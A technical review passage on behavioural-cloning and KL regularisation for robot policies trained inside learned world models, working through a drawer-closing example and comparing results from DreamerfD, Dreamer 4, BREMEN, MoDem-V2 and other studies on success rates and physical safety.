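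Training starts from a copy of the reference policy, so at first every penalty is zero and the slam becomes more probable. Suppose its probability has risen from 0.1% to 1%. The log ratio is then ln 10, or about 2.3. With α = 0.5, the penalty is 1.15, which lowers the slam's value from 1.0 to −0.15, below the gentle push's 0.6, so the next update makes the slam rarer. With α = 0.05, the penalty is only 0.12. The slam still looks best, at 0.88, so its probability keeps rising.

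### A supervised loss on demonstrations

The simplest form of the term needs no reference policy. Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Learning of Deep Visuomotor Policy for Needle Picking*, trained a simulated surgical arm to pick up a suturing needle. Their method, DreamerfD, adds the ordinary cloning loss to DreamerV2's own losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BC}}=-\beta_{bc}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{exp}}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

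The weight $\beta_{bc}$ was 1. A script generated the demonstrations, which covered about 400 attempts, or 8,000 time steps. After roughly 134,000 further steps of practice in the simulator, the policy succeeded in 80% of attempts. The success rate was much lower when Lin and colleagues removed either the BC loss or the reinforcement learning part of the policy's training.

This loss acts only on states that occur in the demonstrations. DreamerfD's imagined rollouts run for 15 steps and can reach other states, where the loss does not directly limit what the policy does. The network may generalise, so that a policy trained to push gently from one position also pushes gently from a nearby one, but the objective does not require this. DreamerfD has some protection because it keeps collecting new experience in the simulator, which can correct the learned model. A method with a frozen model lacks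 that correction.

### A penalty toward a frozen reference policy

A reference policy can supply a comparison in any state, including imagined states that no expert visited. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, use a reference policy in Dreamer 4, an agent for the video game Minecraft. They first train a world model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, then train it further to predict the players' actions and the rewards. The part of the network that predicts actions becomes the policy. Before reinforcement learning begins, they freeze a copy of this policy to use as the reference, which they call a "behavioural prior".

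The policy then practises only in imagined rollouts, which start from recorded situations. At each imagined state, the loss includes $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{prior}})$ with β = 0.3. A separate coefficient, α, balances good outcomes against bad ones. Dreamer 4 crafted an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 test episodes, each an hour long, and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. A skilled person takes about 20 minutes to obtain a diamond. Hafner and colleagues report that imagined practice consistently made the cloned policy more successful and faster, but that comparison does not isolate the prior's contribution. The policy results come from Minecraft, although they also trained the world model on robot recordings and let people steer an imagined arm.

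Chandra and colleagues likewise keep their robot policy close to a frozen clone. The KL version of this term needs fresh actions from the current policy. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), a study of language models, considers this a disadvantage compared with a loss on recorded data. Inside a learned model, it adds little work because training generates those actions anyway.

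The weak point of this form is the reference policy. Once the gripper has drifted off the demonstrated paths, the frozen clone's probabilities are unreliable, but the penalty still pulls the policy towards them as strongly as it does on those paths.

### A cloned starting point and small updates

Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, omit the explicit penalty. Their algorithm, BREMEN, clones the policy that collected the data and starts training from the clone. It limits each update by capping the KL divergence between successive policies, averaged over imagined states, at δ. Matsushima and colleagues call this implicit regularisation.

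The limit applies to each update, not to the total change over all updates. In an idealised version of the algorithm, the policy's distance from the data-collecting policy after T updates is at most a fixed cloning error plus $T\sqrt{\delta/2}$. This distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions, so it cannot exceed 1. With δ = 0.05, a value used in the experiments, the bound exceeds 1 after seven updates and no longer restricts the policy. BREMEN made 6,250 updates in its offline tests, so the bound does not explain why a policy trained this way would stay near its starting point.

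Starting from a cloned policy helped in practice. On the simulated HalfCheetah robot with only 50,000 recorded steps, BREMEN scored 5,823 and cloning alone scored 4,230. ME-TRPO, an earlier method that also combines several learned models with limited updates but does not start from a clone, scored −73. However, a cloned start can lower performance when the data are poor. With recordings of random motion on the four-legged Ant, BREMEN scored 905 and ME-TRPO scored 2,221.

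Matsushima and colleagues also compared BREMEN with versions that had an explicit KL penalty. BREMEN stayed closer to the data-collecting policy, and they concluded that the explicit penalty was unnecessary. But the versions with the penalty did not start from the clone, so the experiment shows only that a cloned start can be more effective than a penalty. For most robot policies, the relevant question is whether a penalty adds anything to a cloned start, which the experiment does not test. A policy that starts as a clone and trains with PPO, as Chandra and colleagues' does, already has much of BREMEN's implicit regularisation even without a BC term.

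| Form | Example | States on which it acts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised loss on demonstrations | DreamerfD | States in the demonstrations | Behaviour everywhere else |
| Penalty toward a frozen reference policy | Dreamer 4 | All imagined states the policy reaches | Whether the reference is sensible in unfamiliar states |
| Cloned start and small updates | BREMEN | Imagined states, relative to the previous policy | Total drift over many updates |

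TD3+BC belongs in the first row, except that its dataset may contain any recorded behaviour, good or bad.

### The two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the direction affects what the term discourages. The version in the training update above, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is the reverse direction. It averages over actions that the trained policy chooses. The forward direction averages over actions that the reference policy chooses:

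$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}\right].$$

The supervised cloning loss is a forward divergence from the expert plus a constant, since it averages over the expert's actions.

If the trained policy slams the drawer half the time and otherwise keeps the reference's proportions, the probabilities above give a reverse divergence of 2.76 and a forward divergence of 0.69. If the reference policy would slam only once in a million times instead of once in a thousand, the reverse divergence rises to 6.2, but the forward divergence stays at 0.69. The forward divergence reflects the halved probability of the demonstrated pushes, but hardly depends on what the policy does instead. The reverse divergence is therefore better suited to keeping a robot away from actions that experts avoid.

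Hafner and colleagues adapted their training objective from *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024), but deliberately reversed the KL term to keep the policy within the range of reasonable behaviour. The original term runs in the forward direction and instead preserves the reference policy's good actions while training removes the bad ones. Abdolmaleki and colleagues found it necessary when learning from bad examples.

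The drawback of the reverse direction is that the policy can drop demonstrated behaviours with little penalty. A policy that always pushes gently has a reverse divergence of only 0.11, but its forward divergence is infinite because it never makes the firm push. *ARMOR* (2026) reports this effect in language models. Increasing the weight on a reverse penalty greatly reduced the reverse divergence, but the forward divergence fell much more slowly, as the models lost some of their earlier ways of reasoning. A robot could lose a recovery movement that the expert used only occasionally.

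Researchers often summarise the difference by calling reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) cautions that this holds in certain parametrised cases. One case where the direction makes no difference is common in robotics. If both policies output an average action plus Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ, and their averages differ by d, both divergences equal

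$$\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

This penalty is the squared error of TD3+BC divided by 2σ². If σ reflects how much the expert's actions varied, the same deviation is penalised more where the expert was more consistent. For example, the penalty for a 2 mm shift is 0.02 if σ is 10 mm and 2 if σ is 1 mm, whereas plain squared error would be the same in both cases.

### The best policy for a single choice

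For a single decision with fixed values Q(a), the regularised problem has an exact solution. The policy maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)Q(a)-\alpha\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives

$$Q(a)-\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}=c,$$

where c is the same for every action. The left-hand side is the value minus the penalty from the training update, so the policy stops changing when no action has an advantage after the penalty. Rearranging gives

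$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,\exp(Q(a)/\alpha)}{\sum_b \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)\,\exp(Q(b)/\alpha)}.$$

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the regularised objective has only one maximum when the reference policy gives every action some probability. The policy at that maximum weights each action's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's predicted value.

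The forward direction has a different solution, which follows from the objective that *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) analyses: $\pi^*(a)=\alpha\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)/(\lambda-Q(a))$, where λ is the number above the highest value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the three pushes, the solutions are:

| α | Gentle push (reverse KL) | Firm push (reverse KL) | Slam (reverse KL) | Slam (forward KL) |
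|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.0% | 11.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 73.5% | 22.0% | 4.5% | 74% |
| 0.05 | 19.5% | 15.9% | 64.6% | 87% |

With reverse KL, the slam is rare at α = 0.1 but becomes the usual choice at α = 0.05. The slam becomes more likely than the gentle push when α falls below 0.4/ln 900, or about 0.059, where 0.4 is the difference in their predicted values and 900 is the ratio of their reference probabilities. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general principle that as the weight shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the reference. With forward KL, the slam becomes the more likely action at a much higher weight, which is consistent with forward KL's insensitivity to how rare the action was.

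The same term can also act against both causes of unsafe behaviour. The slam's predicted value of 1.0 may come from a model error or from a reward that ignores force, but the formula uses only the value, so the slam's small reference probability counts against it in either case. Demonstrations supply information that the reward lacks, such as a person's unstated preference for closing drawers gently. This requires the expert to have behaved safely, because if the demonstrator slammed the drawer half the time, the term would help preserve slamming in the trained policy.

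For the same reason, the term penalises useful departures from the data as well as dangerous ones. If the firm push really is better than the gentle one, a strong penalty still suppresses the shift towards it. At α = 0.5, the firm push's share rises only from 9.9% to 11.8%.

### Why a soft penalty is not a guarantee

A penalty discourages the policy from leaving demonstrated behaviour, but a high enough predicted value will always outweigh it. In the drawer example, keeping the slam to about 1% requires an α of roughly 0.18. If the model instead gave the slam a value of 20, an error like the one in Delgrange and colleagues' example, the same limit would require an α of about 8.8, because the necessary weight grows in proportion to the predicted advantage. At that weight, the firm push stays at 9.9%, and training barely improves the policy. Nobody knows the model's largest error in advance,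 so no one can be certain that a chosen weight is sufficient.

Dreamer 4 reduces this weakness. Its policy update depends only on whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, not by how much, so an imagined reward of 20 affects the update no more than a slight improvement would. The exponential formula does not apply to it directly. A model error can still make the update favour a bad action by making that action look better than expected.

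Small probabilities also add up over an episode. If a robot faced the three-way choice 100 times in an episode and slammed with probability 0.2% each time, about 20% of episodes would contain at least one slam. Even the reference policy, at 0.1%, would slam in about 10% of them. The exact solution never removes an action that the reference policy allows, so the term cannot make a policy safer than its reference in this respect unless the dangerous action also has a low predicted value.

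The penalty is also an average over states, so a policy can keep it low by imitating the expert closely during a long approach and then departing sharply for the few steps of contact, where most of the danger is. An engineer who monitors only the average divergence could miss this.

One alternative, used in BEAR, is to fix a maximum distance and let the algorithm adjust α to respect it. When Wu and colleagues tested this method, α kept rising throughout training, which suggested that the policy almost never met the limit. With adjustment, BEAR behaved like an ordinary penalty with a large weight, and a fixed α performed slightly better.

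### A bound on the error in return

Delgrange and colleagues' theorem gives one formal reason to stay near recorded behaviour. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, had earlier proved another bound on the real return, which simplifies to

$$G_{\mathrm{real}}\;\ge\; G_{\mathrm{model}}-\frac{2\,r_{\max}\,(\gamma\,\epsilon_m+2\,\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The model error, $\epsilon_m$, is the total variation distance between predicted and true outcomes, averaged over the states the data-collecting policy visits, at the time step where that average is largest. The policy distance, $\epsilon_\pi$, is the largest total variation distance between the new policy and the data-collecting policy in any state. If the new policy gains more in the model than the bound subtracts, it is certain to improve in reality.

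These assumptions are hard for a robot to meet. The limit on policy distance must hold in every state, whereas a BC penalty controls an average. Total variation also does not account for how far a prediction is from the outcome. If the model predicts with certainty that the drawer stops at 10 mm and it always stops at 11 mm, the distance is 1, the maximum. Finally, the bound measures distance from the policy that collected the model's training data, but Chandra and colleagues trained their model on play and their reference policy on expert demonstrations. Staying near the reference therefore helps only to the extent that the play recordings also cover what the expert does.

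The bound also guarantees little in the drawer example. With α = 0.5, the policy distance is 0.02. If the model error is 0.01, γ is 0.9 and the largest reward is 1, the bound subtracts 9.8 from a return that cannot exceed 10. At Chandra and colleagues' γ of 0.999, the policy distance would have to be below 0.000025 to reduce the amount subtracted to 10% of the maximum return, even with a perfect model.

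Janner and colleagues themselves call the analysis overly pessimistic. Taken literally, a closely related bound for short rollouts implies that the model should not be used at all. *Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (2020) notes that the policy-distance term remains even when the model is almost perfect, although an ideal algorithm would then search freely among all policies. This suggests that α should fall as the model improves.

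Measurements by Janner and colleagues support the idea behind the bound better than the bound's constants do. They trained a model on one policy's data, then tracked the model's error as they continued to optimise the policy. The error grew as the policy moved away from the original one, but more slowly when the model had more training data. Staying close to the data keeps predictions accurate, and the amount of data affects how close a policy needs to stay.

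Kolev, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Imitation Learning with Conservative World Models*, split the problem differently. Their bound limits how far a policy's real return can fall from the expert's:

$$\big|V^{\mathrm{expert}}-V^{\pi}\big|\le \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{visit}}+\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,E_{\mathrm{model}}.$$

$D_{\mathrm{visit}}$ compares the states and actions that the policy reaches in the model with those that the expert reaches in reality. $E_{\mathrm{model}}$ is the model's average error over the states and actions that the policy visits during imagined rollouts. A BC term mainly reduces $D_{\mathrm{visit}}$, and it reduces $E_{\mathrm{model}}$ only indirectly, by keeping rollouts near states and actions similar to those in the model's training data.

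Kolev and colleagues' method treats imitating the expert and limiting model error separately. To imitate the expert, it starts from a cloned policy, adds a behavioural cloning (BC) loss, and rewards the policy for behaviour that a classifier cannot distinguish from the expert's. To limit model error, it trains several dynamics models and subtracts a penalty from the reward where they disagree. Disagreement is an imperfect measure of error, because models trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake. With 10 to 20 demonstrations per task, the method came close to expert performance on a simulated kitchen task and was the only one tested that learned to rotate two balls in a simulated robot hand. Results depended little on the exact weights of the BC loss and the disagreement penalty. But the main model-based competitor lacked both safeguards, so the comparison does not show how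 much of the gain came from the BC loss.

These bounds concern only return, so they support using BC regularisation to address model error, but not to compensate for a reward that omits force.

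## Experiments that vary the strength of the term

The theory predicts that BC regularisation works best at intermediate weights, which limit model exploitation but still let the policy improve. Two robot studies have tested this by training policies in a frozen world model with different weights on the BC term. Chandra and colleagues made the wider comparison, which includes a run without the term. *Dream to Remember* uses a different form of the term and compares two weights. The two studies share three authors and a world model design, so the second is a follow-up, not an independent replication.

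Both studies measure task success. Neither recorded contact force, joint torque, collisions or damage, and a slammed drawer counts as a closed one.

### Training a diffusion policy in imagination

Chandra and colleagues freeze their world model and success classifier, then use PPO to improve a diffusion policy cloned from 50 demonstrations per skill.

PPO needs to know how probable the policy made each action. This is hard to compute for a diffusion policy, because many different sequences of denoising steps can produce the same action. Chandra and colleagues therefore treat every denoising step as a separate decision. At step k, the policy takes the latent state $z_t$ and a partly denoised action $a^k$, and draws a cleaner version from a Gaussian distribution:

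$$\pi_\theta(a^{k-1}\mid z_t,a^k)=\mathcal N\big(\mu_\theta(z_t,a^k,k),\,\sigma_k^2 I\big).$$

The probability of each denoising step is now easy to compute. After the last step, the world model predicts the result of the finished action and the classifier supplies a reward. Earlier steps also receive this reward, reduced by 1% for each step further from the end.

The frozen clone performs the first 10 of the 20 denoising steps, and practice changes only the last 10. This probably keeps actions closer to the demonstrated ones whatever the value of α.

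### Success rates with the term in place

The CALVIN results below are averages over three training runs. DPPO, the online method that Chandra and colleagues build on, started from the same cloned policies and trained directly in the simulator. The last column shows how many simulator steps it needed to reach the same success rate.

| Task | α | Cloned policy | After imagined practice | Direct practice needed (steps) |
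|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 0.10 | 58% | 74% | 118,000 |
| Close drawer | 0.025 | 59% | 92% | 346,000 |
| Move slider left | 0.05 | 62% | 83% | 271,000 |
| Move slider right | 0.05 | 63% | 83% | 250,000 |
| Turn on lightbulb | 0.05 | 61% | 92% | 303,000 |
| Turn off lightbulb | 0.05 | 36% | 77% | 327,000 |
| Turn on LED | 0.025 | 48% | 86% | 495,000 |
| Turn off LED | 0.05 | 55% | 82% | 277,000 |

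Average success rose from 55% to 84% with the diffusion policy and from 52% to 84% with a simpler Gaussian policy, so the improvement does not depend on the type of policy.

Chandra and colleagues also tested four kitchen tasks from LIBERO-90, a set of 90 tasks in 20 scenes. LIBERO-90's demonstrations provide far less data per scene than CALVIN's play recordings, which makes the world model harder to train. The success rate still rose from 41% to 77% on opening a top drawer, from 54% to 91% on turning on a stove, from 27% to 78% on closing a bottom drawer, and from 75% to 100% on closing a top drawer.

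These tasks needed different amounts of training to improve steadily without model exploitation. Chandra and colleagues used three million imagined steps for the two top-drawer tasks, two million for the stove and one million for the bottom drawer. They therefore still had to decide when to stop training, even with the BC term.

For the real Franka arm, they trained policies to open the drawer, close it and push the cabinet's slider to the right, using about two million imagined steps each. They ran 20 attempts per skill from fixed starting positions and averaged the results over three training runs. The fully trained policies succeeded substantially more often than the cloned ones on all three skills. None of the trials omitted the BC term, so they are evidence for the whole method but don't isolate the term's effect.

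Chandra and colleagues also tried to learn from the play recordings without imagined practice. They used conservative Q-learning, an offline algorithm that lowers the estimated values of unfamiliar actions, and every run diverged. However, the reward labels for these runs came from an image classifier with a precision of 0.41, compared with 0.89 for the one used in imagined practice, so the comparison is weak evidence about which way of learning is better.

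### Removing or strengthening the term

With α = 0, the policy had high success rates in imagination but considerably lower ones in what Chandra and colleagues call the real environment, which for the CALVIN tasks is the simulator. With α = 0.5, it barely improved on the cloned policy. Intermediate values gave the best results.

Matsushima and colleagues' experiments left open whether an explicit penalty adds anything to a cloned start, and the run at α = 0 helps to answer this. Without the penalty, the cloned start, small PPO updates and partly frozen denoising steps were not enough to keep the policy from learning behaviour that failed outside the model.

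Chandra and colleagues attribute the failure to errors in the world model, but the classifier may instead have scored imagined failures as successes. The success rates also don't show how the policy failed, for example whether it stopped short of the drawer or struck the cabinet.

Chandra and colleagues chose 0.05 as the default weight and changed it for three tasks where another value performed better. They used 0.10 for opening the drawer, four times the weight they used for closing it. They don't explain the difference. It may be that opening requires the gripper to catch the handle, so fewer departures from the demonstrations succeed, while almost any firm push will close the drawer.

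The drawer-opening task had the largest weight and the smallest improvement, at 17 percentage points. The two tasks with the smallest weight improved by 33 and 38 points. This fits the expected trade-off between preventing exploitation of the learned model and leaving the policy room to improve, but the tasks differ in other ways. Choosing the weights based on policy performance may have made the reported success rates slightly optimistic.

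### A problem with the printed loss

The loss that Chandra and colleagues print cannot produce these results if it is read literally. In the notation used here, it is

$$\mathcal L_\theta=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{PPO}}-\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\Big[\sum_{k}\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^{k-1}\mid z_t,a^k)\Big].$$

The actions in the second term come from $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the policy before the current update, and the frozen reference policy scores them. Neither the actions nor their scores depend on the parameters θ that the update changes, so the term's gradient is zero and α would have no effect on training.

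The signs are also inconsistent. The PPO term, as printed, is a quantity to maximise, but maximising the whole expression would favour actions that have low probability under the reference policy.

There are two natural ways to repair the term. One is to treat the reference policy's log probability as an extra reward, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[Q(a)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\big].$$

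Unlike a reverse KL penalty, this does not reward the policy for keeping a variety of actions, so the best policy always chooses the single action with the highest total. In the earlier example with three pushes, it always pushes gently if α is above about 0.059 and always slams if α is lower. With reverse KL, the probability of a slam changes gradually with α.

The other repair is to draw actions from the reference policy and score them under the trained one:

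$$-\alpha\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a)\big].$$

This is a forward KL penalty plus a constant, and its gradient pulls the trained policy towards the clone. Chandra and colleagues' published command for closing the drawer switches on a separate BC loss and sets its coefficient to 0.025, as in the paper. DPPO's public code contains the functions for this second version. It can generate actions with the frozen policy, including the intermediate denoising steps, and calculate their probability under the trained policy. This makes the second version more likely, but does not prove that the experiments used it.

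The choice between forward and reverse KL matters less here than in the example with three pushes, because at any one denoising step both policies use a Gaussian with the same spread $\sigma_k$, which makes the two divergences equal. The two versions still differ in the partly denoised actions at which they compare the policies. If the reference policy generates these actions, most comparisons are near actions it would choose, and few are near unusual actions that the trained policy has discovered.

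### An anchor on the finished action

*Dream to Remember* freezes the cloned policy and trains a small "steering" network to select the noise that the policy starts from. Denoising is deterministic in this method, so the starting noise determines the action. In CALVIN, the network sets 28 numbers at a time, one for each of the seven action values over four steps.

Steering restricts the robot to actions that the frozen policy can generate, but these can still be unusual. The method clips each noise value to between −3 and 3. If all 28 values were 3, the noise vector would have a length of about 16, versus about 5.3 for a typical random draw. Such noise would almost never have appeared in the frozen policy's training, and the resulting output could be unlike anything in the demonstrations.

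The BC term therefore compares finished actions. Let $f(s,w)$ be the action that the frozen policy produces from noise w in state s, and let $\mu(s)$ be the steering network's average choice of noise. The term is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{BC}}=\mathbb E_{s,\;w_0\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[\lVert f(s,\mu(s))-f(s,w_0)\rVert^2\big].$$

It measures the squared distance between the steered action and one that the frozen policy produces from ordinary noise. For a given state, this equals

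$$\lVert f(s,\mu(s))-\bar f(s)\rVert^2+\text{constant},$$

where $\bar f(s)$ is the frozen policy's average action. The term thus pulls the robot towards the clone's average action, which may differ from anything the clone usually does. Suppose experts reach around a vase on the left half the time and on the right half the time. The average path goes straight through the vase. The frozen policy may be unable to produce that path, but the penalty would still favour the available action closest to it.

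Minimising this loss directly also requires derivatives of the frozen policy's output with respect to its noise. *Dream to Remember* describes steering as needing only the policy's outputs, but this direct calculation would be impossible for a policy whose internals are inaccessible.

*Dream to Remember* compared behavioural cloning weights of α = 0.005 and α = 0.05 on the CALVIN task of turning off the lightbulb. The policy with the larger weight learned faster and reached a higher final success rate. The paper warns that with a small weight, the policy can take shortcuts and exploit the world model, then perform poorly in the real environment. It reports the comparison for only this task and did not test α = 0 or a weight above 0.05.

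The chosen weight was 0.05 in both studies, but Chandra and colleagues' weight multiplies a log probability, while the weight in this study multiplies a squared distance between actions. For a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, a given squared distance changes the log probability by 50 times that distance. An engineer who switched from one form to the other would have to choose the weight again.

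*Dream to Remember* also tested a real Franka arm, using the same α = 0.05 as in CALVIN. It trained the arm in imagination to open a drawer, then move a slider left, then turn on an LED. The frozen policy succeeded in 50–55% of attempts. Steering improved success on the three tasks by 40, 20 and 30 percentage points when the robot first learned them. Each rate comes from 20 attempts, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 16 points. The 40-point gain is fairly convincing, but the 20-point gain amounts to four extra successes and could be due to chance.

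### The states where the penalty applies

A BC term reliably affects behaviour only in the states where it is computed. *Dream to Remember* provides evidence for this from robots that must learn one task without forgetting others.

It reran Chandra and colleagues' method on a single policy that could already perform all eight CALVIN tasks. After practice on one task, average success on that task rose from 64% to 79%, but average success over all eight tasks fell by 44 points. The BC term compared the new policy with the old one during the practised task, while the updates changed network weights that the other tasks also used.

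*Dream to Remember* then added a second penalty, which kept the policy close to its earlier behaviour in imagined states from the other seven tasks. The loss shrank to 13 points. Combining this penalty with steering raised the average by 1.6 points.

The study compared several versions of the second penalty on LIBERO while a robot learned eight tasks in sequence. All versions used the same weight, but they compared the steering network with its earlier behaviour in different states.

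| States used for the second penalty | Average success after eight tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Images of the current task, paired with other tasks' instructions | 25% |
| First images of the other tasks | 36% |
| Stored rollouts of the other tasks | 74% |
| Imagined rollouts of the other tasks | 75% |

A penalty applied only to images from the start of a task gave little protection later in the task. A safety penalty that covered the gripper's approach but not the moment of contact would have the same problem.

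This second penalty has its own weight, λ, which *Dream to Remember* varied on the slider task in CALVIN. With λ = 0, the robot forgot more of the other tasks, and with a very large λ it struggled to learn the new one. The default was 0.005. The trade-off is similar to the one for α, but this penalty prevents forgetting and does not address errors in the world model.

### Practice with real rewards

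*Dream to Remember* set α to 0 for the new LIBERO tasks because the robot practised in the simulator and received its true success signal. According to the paper, there is nothing to exploit when the reward is real.

This is correct for errors in a learned model or classifier, but not for an incomplete reward, such as a true success signal that ignores force. An engineer concerned about force would have reason to keep the BC term even during direct practice. Steering leaves some protection at α = 0 because the frozen policy still generates every action.

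The robot trained in the simulator because the available world model was too inaccurate for the new tasks. That model, A2World, was trained on 2.1 million real-robot trajectories and four LIBERO task suites, but not on LIBERO-90. To test it, *Dream to Remember* took 50 expert demonstrations per suite and replayed their actions inside the model, starting from the same scenes. It cloned one policy from the original demonstrations and another from the imagined replays, then ran both in the simulator.

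| Tasks | Cloned from real demonstrations | Cloned from imagined replays |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 74.5% | 70.3% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 82.4% | 88.9% |
| LIBERO-Long | 45.8% | 46.0% |
| Eight LIBERO-90 tasks | 74.9% | 19.6% |

The imagined replays were about as useful as the real demonstrations on the four familiar suites but much less useful on the eight new tasks, so the model's predictions there were unreliable even for actions an expert had chosen. *Dream to Remember* concluded that a policy trained in this model would exploit its errors, but did not train one to confirm this.

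A good result on this test would be less informative than a bad one, because the replays use only expert actions, while reinforcement learning searches for actions that look better than the expert's.

Chandra and colleagues also used human actions to check their real-robot model, so the same caution applies. Given two frames of an unseen recording and the actions that followed, the model predicted the next 80 steps, or about 11 seconds, and its predictions kept track of the arm and objects.

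### Choosing α for a robot

An engineer can't choose α by maximising the success rate in imagination, because Chandra and colleagues' policy with α = 0 did well by that measure.

One alternative is to tune the weight in a simulator and transfer it to the robot, as *Dream to Remember* did. Its CALVIN scene closely matched the real table, with the same kind of arm, a similar cabinet and the same type of action. The method also divides rewards by a running estimate of their size, which makes a weight easier to reuse when the reward scale changes. A weight of 0.05 worked on the real arm, but the study did not test other weights there. The fourfold difference between opening and closing a drawer in CALVIN suggests that one default will not suit every task.

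Tests in a simulator also cannot show whether the real robot's world model has worse errors than the simulated robot's. More accurate models should need less regularisation, but neither study varied α and model accuracy together. An engineer could score policies in a second world model trained on different recordings, which might expose some of the first model's errors. Both models would still be unreliable in situations neither set of recordings covers.

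Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that improvement inside the learned model does not guarantee success on the robot, and that engineers must test intermediate versions of the policy there. Such tests can take far fewer steps than training on the robot. Testing three saved versions at each of four weights, with 20 attempts per version, would take 240 attempts. At 72 steps per attempt, the limit in *Dream to Remember*'s hardware trials, that is about 17,000 steps, a twentieth of the direct practice that DPPO needed for the drawer-closing task.

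Testing is safer if the engineer begins with a large α and little training, because the first policies then stay close to the clone, whose behaviour is already known. The engineer can then lower α or lengthen training in small steps, and stop if the success rate begins to fall. They would also need to measure force, which success rates do not measure, and set a force limit at which the robot stops.

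## Whether staying near demonstrations makes robots physically safer

No published study of a robot arm appears to have directly tested whether BC regularisation makes the robot physically safer. Such a test would train two policies in the same learned model, one with the BC term and one without, then run both on hardware and count excessive forces, collisions and safety stops. Chandra and colleagues removed the term but measured only success, which can't show whether the robot was safer. *MOTO* (Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues, 2024) also measured only success when it removed a BC term from another method that trains policies in a learned model. The nearest evidence comes from a real arm that explored close to its demonstrations, and from driving studies that count collisions.

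### A real arm that explored near its demonstrations

*MoDem-V2* (Lancaster, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) taught a Franka arm four tasks: pushing an object across a table, pushing one up an incline, lifting a juice container out of a bin, and turning a water bottle upright with a multi-fingered hand. It builds on MoDem, an earlier algorithm that had worked well in simulation. MoDem clones a policy from a few demonstrations, runs it with added noise to collect several thousand more steps, and trains a world model and a value function on the results.

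After that, MoDem chooses actions by planning. At each step it samples about 500 sequences of five actions, each covering 0.4 seconds, and uses the world model to predict where each sequence leads. It scores a sequence by adding the predicted reward to the estimated value of the final state. The robot's next action comes from an average of the sequences, weighted heavily toward those with higher scores.

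Most of the sampled sequences come from the whole range of possible actions, but the model was trained only on actions close to the cloned policy's. Many of the sequences therefore fall outside its training data, and the planner tends to choose those whose value it overestimates. An action in these tasks is a target position for the gripper, and steps are 80 milliseconds apart, so the gripper has to move violently when consecutive targets are far from each other.

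On the real incline, MoDem pushed so hard that it triggered a safety fault within its first two episodes of exploration, even though the robot's software already limited speed, acceleration and torque. Lancaster and colleagues explain that such fixed limits are hard to set, since tight ones can stop the robot from doing the task and loose ones allow dangerous actions.

MoDem-V2 changes how the robot chooses its actions. At the start of practice, a policy cloned from ten demonstrations chooses every action. The probability that a planner chooses instead then rises steadily from 0 to 1, over 100,000 steps for most tasks. The planner considers only action sequences that learned policies propose. It scores each sequence with five value functions and subtracts ten times the standard deviation of the scores from their average. For example, a sequence with an average score of 0.8 and a standard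 deviation of 0.05 gets 0.3, and ranks below one that all five functions score at 0.5.

In simulation, Lancaster and colleagues counted a safety violation when a joint exceeded the manufacturer's torque limit or the gripper or hand pressed with more than 100 N. MoDem and MoDem-V2 both had few violations while they followed the cloned policy. When planning began, MoDem's violations rose sharply and its success rate dropped. MoDem-V2 generally had far fewer violations throughout training and learned the tasks with a similar amount of practice or less. The study plots these counts as curves and doesn't give totals.

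Lancaster and colleagues also added each change to MoDem separately. Each reduced violations on most tasks, but on bin picking, violations increased when they added only the policy-based sampling or only the five value functions. Adding only the gradual handover was generally safer than adding only the value functions, though the robot usually learned faster with the value functions.

Penalising torque in the reward reduced torque later in training but did not prevent the initial surge, even with weights spanning three orders of magnitude. The robot had to exert too much torque before it could learn from the penalty. A policy that practises in a learned model could learn to avoid excessive torque without damaging anything, but only if the model predicts torque.

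On hardware, MoDem-V2 outperformed the cloned policy on all four tasks after about two hours of practice or less. Lancaster and colleagues report on the project's website that it reached 40% success on the water-bottle task after slightly more than an hour. At 12.5 actions per second, an hour is 45,000 steps, so under the published schedule the cloned policy was still choosing about half the training actions at that point. Lancaster and colleagues considered MoDem too dangerous to evaluate fully on the real arm, so the evidence for comparing safety on hardware comes mainly from the fault on the incline.

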